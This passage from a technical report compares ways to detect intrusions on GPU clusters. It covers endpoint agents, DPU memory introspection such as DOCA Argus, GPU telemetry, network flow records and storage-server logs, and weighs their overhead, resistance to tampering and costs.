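A small script on randomly chosen nodes could start a harmless program with a unique number in its command line, connect to a server the operator owns, create a marked file, and log in to another node of the same job. It should run at quiet moments and at busy ones, such as when the job starts or saves a checkpoint. The operator should then report what share of each type of event arrived and how long the events took to arrive. If 300 events of one type all arrive, the true loss rate for that type is probably below 1%.

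The agent's own count of lost records is a useful but incomplete check, because it doesn't include records lost on the way to the central system. Alerts are less reliable than counts. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* describes an older version whose default setting allowed only one alert about lost events every 30 seconds, so a single alert could indicate either a brief problem or a long failure.

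With the arrival rate, an operator can compare settings by the events they deliver as well as by how much they slow the job. If the full agent slows the job by 1% and delivers 70% of the test events, while a reduced setting slows it by 0.2% and delivers 99% of the program starts and connections, the reduced setting may well give investigators more useful evidence.

### Does the agent pay for itself?

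Suppose a cluster has 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, runs all year, and could earn or save $2 for every GPU-hour. All three are assumptions. If the agent slows every job by 1%, the operator loses the equivalent of 80 GPUs, and the yearly cost is

80 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.4 million

Suppose also that a serious intrusion would cost $50 million. To pay for itself, the agent must then reduce the yearly probability of such an intrusion by

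$1.4 million / $50 million ≈ 2.8 percentage points

Whether that is plausible depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 5% a year, the agent has to prevent more than half of these intrusions. If it is 2%, even a perfect agent isn't worth the money. At a slowdown of 0.1%, the yearly cost falls to about $140,000 and the required reduction to 0.28 percentage points. With a 5% risk, the agent then needs to prevent only about one intrusion in 18.

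| Slowdown | Yearly cost | Reduction needed, $5 million incident | $50 million incident | $500 million incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.14 million | 2.8 points | 0.28 points | 0.028 points |
| 1% | $1.4 million | 28 points | 2.8 points | 0.28 points |
| 3% | $4.2 million | 84 points | 8.4 points | 0.84 points |

At a 0.1% slowdown, other costs start to matter. Licences at the $100 per node assumed earlier would add $100,000 a year. If the agent also crashed one node a month during a job that used the whole cluster and saved hourly checkpoints, the lost work would come to about $96,000 a year. These would raise the total to about $340,000 and the required reduction to nearly 0.7 percentage points.

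The calculation is more useful for choosing between settings than for deciding whether to have an agent. If a reduced setting costs 0.1% and the full agent costs 1%, the full agent's extra features have to lower the yearly risk by another 2.5 percentage points. Recording file-read events on a university cluster with mostly public data is unlikely to lower it that much. For a company whose model weights are worth $500 million, the extra features have to lower the risk by only about 0.25 points, so the case for them is much stronger.

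The weakest input is the agent's effect on the probability of an intrusion, which nobody has measured. An agent that prevents no intrusions may still be valuable if early detection reduces the cost of an incident from $50 million to $10 million. In that case, the yearly probability of an incident at which the agent breaks even is its yearly cost divided by the $40 million saved, or about 3.5% for a 1% slowdown and 0.35% for a 0.1% slowdown.

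## Tests of other sensors: network processors, GPU telemetry and storage logs

An operator who finds that an agent slows the compute nodes too much can collect some of the same evidence from other sensors. A DPU, a network card with its own processor and operating system, can read the host's memory from outside. Most clusters already record how busy each GPU is, and network switches and storage servers can log the traffic they handle. None of these sensors hooks the job's system calls, but each records less than a full agent, and few independent researchers have tested them as security tools.

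### Reading the host's memory from a network card

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a widely used DPU, is in effect a small server on a card. It has 16 Arm cores running Ubuntu, 32 GB of memory and a 400-gigabit network connection, according to *SkimROOT* (2025), which used one to filter physics data. The card plugs into the host's PCIe bus, as a GPU does, and can copy data from the host's memory without involving the host's processor.

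NVIDIA's security software for the card is called DOCA Argus, after DOCA, its toolkit for programming DPUs. Argus copies pieces of the host kernel's memory and uses them to identify which programs are running. This is difficult because raw memory is only a series of bytes. Linux keeps a record for each process, and each record holds the address of the next. To follow this chain, Argus needs the address of the first record and the positions of the program's name and the next address within each record.

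Those positions differ between kernel versions. Argus tries to identify the kernel and choose a matching map automatically. If that fails, NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* tells administrators to build the map from the kernel's debugging data and rebuild it after every kernel update. A kernel update can therefore leave a DPU unable to monitor the host, much as it can degrade an agent, although Argus logs an error when it finds no matching map. The first version of Argus also supported only one of the two ways large x86 servers organise their memory.

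Argus reports much the same information as an EDR agent, including processes with their command lines and file hashes, open files, TCP connections and containers. It raises an alert if it finds, for example, a hidden process or a command shell that takes its input from a remote machine. NVIDIA's newer version for BlueField-3 and later cards also records which process is using which GPU.

Argus differs from an agent mainly in that it takes snapshots, and the administrator sets the pause between scans. If it scans once a second, a download tool that runs for 200 milliseconds has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in a snapshot. A cryptocurrency miner that runs for 12 hours will appear, but the record of how it got there may be incomplete.

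Scanning more often is not always possible. *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs*, by Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues, describes tests of a related NVIDIA library at the University of South Carolina. The DPU could list processes quickly enough to do so often, but listing each process's open files or loaded libraries was too slow for continuous monitoring because the DPU had to go through the processes one by one. The team has not yet tested its system on real malware.

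Argus also raises some of its most serious alerts when a container runs a program that was not in its original image. This should work well on inference hosts, where hundreds of containers may start from the same image and repeat the same work all day. It is much less useful on a research cluster, where many programs are new or run outside containers.

### What an intruder on the host can still do

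An intruder with administrator rights can usually stop an endpoint agent, but stopping Argus from the host is much harder. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) describes a set-up in which the DPU appears to the host as a standard network card and the host has no access to its management functions. Administrators reach those functions through a separate controller on a separate network.

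The intruder can still tamper with what Argus reads, because the kernel's records are in the host's memory. Malware has long hidden processes by removing their records from the kernel's process list. Argus's alert for hidden processes targets this trick, but nobody seems to have published a test of how many variants it catches.

Argus also depends on a setting in the host's kernel. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* requires administrators of ordinary servers to turn off the IOMMU, the component that restricts which memory each device may access, or put it in passthrough mode. An intruder could presumably reverse that setting and restart the node. The DPU's reads would then fail, though the sudden failure would give the operator something to investigate.

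Relaxing the IOMMU is also risky because an attacker could take over a device that can read all of the host's memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMAArmor*, call the threat from such devices severe. Lyakhov and Michael, in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, demonstrate it on a BlueField-3. They bypassed the check meant to stop the card from starting altered software, installed malware that loads before the card's operating system, and showed how to attack the host's memory from there. NVIDIA's deployment guide also requires the same administrator password on the controllers of all the DPUs that its management framework handles, so one stolen password could put all of those cards at risk.

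A separate device can also protect records that the host itself collects. According to *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), sending every audit record to a safe place immediately slows the machine too much, so existing systems protect records in batches, in some cases after tens of seconds. An intruder can alter the records during that delay. *HARDLOG* puts them on a dedicated audit device instead. This keeps the detail that snapshots lose, but the host still has to produce the records, so the hooks still add overhead to the job.

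### How fast, and at what cost to the job

NVIDIA advertises threat detection "up to 1,000x faster" than software-only agentless approaches, with no impact on the performance of AI workloads. Its announcement describes no test behind either claim. The speed claim also doesn't cover EDR agents, whose hooks record events as they happen. For example, if a software-only agentless method took an hour to notice a new process, one 1,000 times faster would still take 3.6 seconds.

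*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper on a similar system, reports a more modest figure. Using a BlueField-2, the previous generation of the card, the system detected changes 4.3 times as fast as earlier work. The paper also reports that the card could monitor tens of virtual machines at once without hindering the host. All but one of the authors worked at NVIDIA, so this isn't independent evidence either.

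No independent test seems to have measured how many intrusions such a system misses, how often it raises false alarms, or how much it slows a GPU job. A slowdown would most likely come from the connection between the card and the host. *Characterizing Off-path SmartNIC for Accelerating Distributed Systems* (2022) reports that a single PCIe link carries all traffic between a BlueField-2 and its host, so memory scans share that link with the job's network traffic.

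The scans probably add little load to the link between the DPU and the host. If each scan copied 20 megabytes and the DPU scanned ten times a second, the scans would need 1.6 gigabits per second. *SkimROOT* gives the BlueField-3's bandwidth to the host as up to 1,000 gigabits per second, so they would use less than 0.2% of it. Both scan figures are assumptions, but an operator could check the result in an afternoon with one node and a job that uses the network heavily.

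#### Does a DPU see RDMA?

A DPU is well placed to inspect RDMA traffic, which bypasses the host's kernel and any agent there. In what *SkimROOT* calls embedded mode, all traffic to and from the host goes through the DPU, but in separated host mode, traffic can reach the host without going through the DPU. An operator who buys DPUs for security therefore needs embedded mode, which Argus also requires.

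However, all the network events and alerts in the Argus manual concern TCP connections, so Argus leaves the RDMA blind spot open. The DPU it runs on could inspect RDMA traffic, as the *JANUS* design does, but only traffic that passes through it. Many GPU servers send traffic between GPUs through separate network cards, so an operator would also have to check the wiring. NVIDIA's statement that one BlueField can monitor an entire node is plausible for the host's memory but not for all its network traffic.

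### GPU and job telemetry

Operators already collect counters from their GPUs to find faults and wasted capacity. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month of readings from Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California with 1,792 GPU nodes. Perlmutter collects them with LDMS, a monitoring system for large clusters, which gets its GPU data from DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for managing data-centre GPUs.

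Every ten seconds, the system records each GPU's utilization, memory use, energy use and temperature, and how much data it exchanges with the host and other GPUs. Separate counters cover the parts of the chip that handle different kinds of arithmetic. Users can't change the ten-second interval.

The readings include a time, a node and a GPU, but no job number. Cankur and colleagues identified the job by checking the Slurm scheduler's records for the one running on that node at that time. This works well on Perlmutter because a job always receives all four GPUs in a node. Where several users share a node, an operator would also need to know which GPUs the scheduler assigned to each user.

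The study examined performance, and nobody searched its data for intruders, but a miner might still stand out in the counters it used. Mining mostly repeats integer operations, which NVIDIA's counters group with single-precision arithmetic. A mining GPU should keep that part of the chip busy for hours, leave the tensor units used for AI almost idle, and exchange very little data with anything else. Some legitimate simulations probably look similar. Using a single node is no cause for suspicion either, since 85% of the 75,703 jobs did so.

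A security team would need to keep readings that performance researchers discard. Cankur and colleagues removed readings that matched no job, jobs by staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs that barely used their GPUs. These filters make sense for studying workloads, but a busy GPU on a node with no job is one of the clearest signs of misuse, and an attacker can do more damage with a stolen staff account than with a student's.

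#### The overhead of counters

Perlmutter's GPU readings amount to about six values per node per second. The cluster performance monitor that slowed the AMG program by 9% on 1,024 nodes read far more. In *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019), its developers, Netti, Guillen and colleagues, also tested lighter settings on single nodes. With 1,000 sensors or fewer, the monitor always slowed the Linpack benchmark by less than 1%.

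Their monitor also uses aligned wake-ups, taking readings at the same moment on every node. The nodes then send their data at different times. Security agent vendors could copy both features.

Most of these counters come from software on the host, so they have some of an agent's weaknesses. In May 2026, for example, NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence, which uses an agent on every GPU node to send telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud (NVIDIA, 2026). The service can also verify firmware integrity, which an ordinary endpoint agent can't do reliably. But an intruder with administrator rights could probably stop the agent or feed it false readings. Operators who refuse EDR on their compute nodes because of the overhead may already run several telemetry agents there.

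#### Recognising a program by its behaviour

Power readings from outside the node are much harder to falsify. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) tested whether such readings alone could identify the standard scientific benchmarks running on a rack of servers at the computing centre that runs Perlmutter. When the rack ran only one program at a time, the researchers identified most programs with precision and recall as high as 90%. Precision is the share of identifications that were correct, and recall is the share of a program's runs that the method found. A rack on a busy cluster often runs several jobs at once, which makes the signal harder to read.

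Counters inside the processor give a clearer signal. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recognised mining from hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), which record low-level processor events. They covered all the cryptocurrencies mined by the ten largest pools, and their classifier was nearly perfect with samples of only five seconds. Disguising a mining program's name wouldn't hide it, because the method recognises the calculation itself. The method would have suited Lengau, the hacked South African cluster, because nearly all its nodes had no GPUs.

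These results look less impressive when miners are rare. Suppose one job in 10,000 on Perlmutter is a miner, which would be seven or eight in the month that Cankur and colleagues studied. A classifier that catches 90% of miners and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs would find about seven of them and raise roughly 757 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Staff would have to check about 25 jobs a day, which is possible but tedious, and they might well stop checking before they found a miner.

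Some simple checks would reduce the number of flagged jobs. An operator could compare each job with earlier jobs from the same account, or flag a job only if it also keeps a connection to an outside server open for hours. A site that runs only a few known AI workloads has a much easier task than a university with hundreds of research groups.

Even a perfect classifier would show only what kind of calculation a job performed. The scheduler adds the account name, but in the stolen-account example that name is the student's. The counters don't record file names or network addresses. An intruder who copied the research group's files with an ordinary program would leave the GPU readings unchanged.

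### When the monitor is the weakness

Monitoring data can also help attackers. DCGM Exporter is a small web service that publishes a server's GPU readings for other software to collect. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, researchers at the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters were open to anyone. The servers reported over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organisations.

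None of the exporters required a password, so anyone could see which GPUs a server had, how busy they were and whether they were producing errors. A thief could use this information to find idle GPUs for mining. Lava also found 12,096 open copies of Node Exporter, a similar tool for the rest of the server, on machines with fast network adapters. These copies disclosed the adapters' firmware versions, and some also disclosed the kernel version, so an attacker could look up known flaws in those versions.

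About a quarter of the hosts running DCGM Exporter also exposed its debugging pages. An attacker could make the exporter run out of memory and crash by sending many requests to these pages at once. The requests could also use enough processor time and memory to slow a training job on the same host. The researchers found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container, after first assuming that operators had made a mistake. NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on 28 July and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10.

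Version 4.8.2 fixes the problem, and current versions turn the debugging pages off by default. Operators should also keep exporters on a private network. The flaw is a problem for anyone who relies on GPU readings to detect miners, because an intruder could crash the exporter before starting a miner. Missing readings should therefore raise an alarm, as suspicious ones do.

### Network records and copies

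A network sensor can store either a summary of each connection or its full contents. The summary, usually called a flow record, gives the two addresses, the time and the number of bytes, and takes up very little space even if the connection carried a terabyte. The switch or firewall produces the record, so the compute node does no extra work.

Copying all the traffic inside a GPU cluster quickly becomes impractical, because one 400-gigabit connection at full speed carries 180 terabytes an hour. Copying traffic at the cluster's outside connection is more realistic, because that connection is usually much slower than the internal network and stolen data has to leave the cluster.

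SSH and HTTPS encrypt the contents of nearly all traffic that leaves a cluster, so an investigator often learns little more from a full copy of the traffic than from the flow record. The addresses, times and volumes remain visible, which should be enough to reveal a theft as large as the one alleged in Tianjin.

A careful thief could stay below any fixed limit. At 10 megabytes per second, an unremarkable rate on a research network, the thief could copy out a terabyte of model weights in about 28 hours. Argus can raise an alert when a single TCP connection carries too much data, but the thief could split the terabyte over 1,000 connections of a gigabyte each. An alert on each node's daily total would be harder to evade.

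Miners exchange little data with their servers, so traffic volume doesn't reveal them either. But they communicate with those servers for as long as they run, and a sensor may recognise the address of a public mining pool. An intruder can hide that address by sending the traffic through another hijacked machine.

RDMA transfers bypass the kernel on each node, but they still pass through the cluster's internal switches like other traffic. The switches can count the volume and, in principle, copy samples. A sensor at the cluster's outside connection would miss both RDMA transfers and the intruder's login from one compute node to another, so operators who want evidence of movement between nodes also need flow records from the internal switches.

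### Storage-server logs

On a parallel file system, a compute node must send a request to a server before it can open a file. The server can log the time, the file, the user ID and the node. In the stolen-account example, this log could show which files the intruder read from the group's folder, even if the compute node had no agent and has since restarted. Network encryption doesn't affect the log, because the server has to identify each file to open it.

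Logging every opened file can produce a lot of data. In the earlier data loader example, one node opened about 2,800 images a second. At 100 bytes per record, a hundred such nodes would add 2.4 terabytes to the log each day, and almost all of it would show training jobs reading their own training data. An operator could leave those datasets out and record only access to home directories, model weights and other sensitive folders. Excluding the datasets from the storage log is safer than excluding them in an endpoint agent, because it doesn't affect the agent's other records.

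The user ID is the least reliable part of the record. On many clusters the compute node supplies it, and someone with administrator rights on the node can pretend to be another user. The node's address is harder to fake, and the scheduler's log shows which account held that node at the time. If the user ID doesn't match that account, the operator has good reason to investigate.

A storage log also can't show what happened to a file after the node read it, and a read alone is weak evidence of theft because researchers read their own files constantly. Combining the log with network records helps, for instance if a node reads 40 gigabytes from a folder it has never used and then sends 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. An intruder could make the match harder to spot by compressing the data before sending it or by waiting a week between the two steps. No published test seems to measure how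 often comparing storage and network records would reveal a theft from a cluster.

### The sensors compared

Nobody seems to have run all these sensors on one cluster during the same simulated attack. In this table, the overheads for agents and GPU telemetry come from tests of similar software, and most of the other entries are inferences from how the sensors work.

| Sensor | Overhead for the job | Resistance to tampering | Detail | Ability to respond |
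|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full host agent | Around 1% for calculation; 20% or more for some file-heavy work | Low against an intruder with administrator rights, though uploaded events are safe | Programs, files and connections as they happen | Can kill a process or isolate the node |
| DPU reading host memory | None according to NVIDIA; not independently tested | High, but the DPU itself needs protection | Snapshots of programs, files and TCP connections | Can cut the traffic that passes through it |
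| GPU telemetry | Probably under 1% | Low if software on the host collects it | Load, memory, power and type of arithmetic | None by itself |
| Power readings from the rack | None | High | Type of program at best | None by itself |
| Network flow records | None on the node | High | Addresses, times and volumes | A firewall can block the connection |
| Storage-server log | Small unless the servers are overloaded | High, but the user's number may be false | Which node opened which file | Servers can refuse further access |

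Staff can cancel a job through the scheduler whichever sensor raised the alarm, so the response column matters less than it might seem. A DPU has one advantage here, which is that it can isolate an infected machine on the network without relying on the machine's operating system. Orenbach and colleagues demonstrated such isolation with their DPU. If a server has several network cards, however, the operator has to disconnect all of them.

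### Which combinations would catch the stolen account

The cheapest combination is GPU telemetry and the scheduler's log, which many clusters already have. It might flag the intruder's job as a probable miner within minutes, and it would show that the job ran under the student's account. Staff could then cancel the job and call the student, but they wouldn't know where the miner came from and would probably miss the second node and the copied files.

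Flow records would add the download, the miner's outside connection and, if the internal switches keep records, the login to the second node. A storage log would add the names of the group's files. With all four sources and synchronised clocks, an investigator could reconstruct most of the intrusion without an endpoint agent on any compute node. The investigator would mainly lack the order in which programs started one another and anything the intruder did within a node without using the network or shared storage. Someone would also have to write software to combine the four sources, whereas an EDR agent provides most of that history in one place.

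Adding Argus or a similar system would fill part of that gap by recording the miner's name, command line and hash, and connecting the outside traffic to that process. It might still miss the short download. In theory, a DPU combined with the scheduler and storage logs is therefore the closest substitute for a full agent, especially against an intruder who gains administrator rights, but this combination also has the least independent evidence behind it.

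The cheaper combinations of sensors would miss a quieter intruder. Suppose the same person submits no miner and only uses a Python program to read a few private keys from shared storage. GPU telemetry would show an idle or ordinary job, and the flow records would show a few extra kilobytes. Only the storage log, or a host sensor that records file opens, would provide useful evidence. Someone would still have to notice that a student's job had opened other people's keys, so an alert for that event is more useful than another general-purpose sensor.
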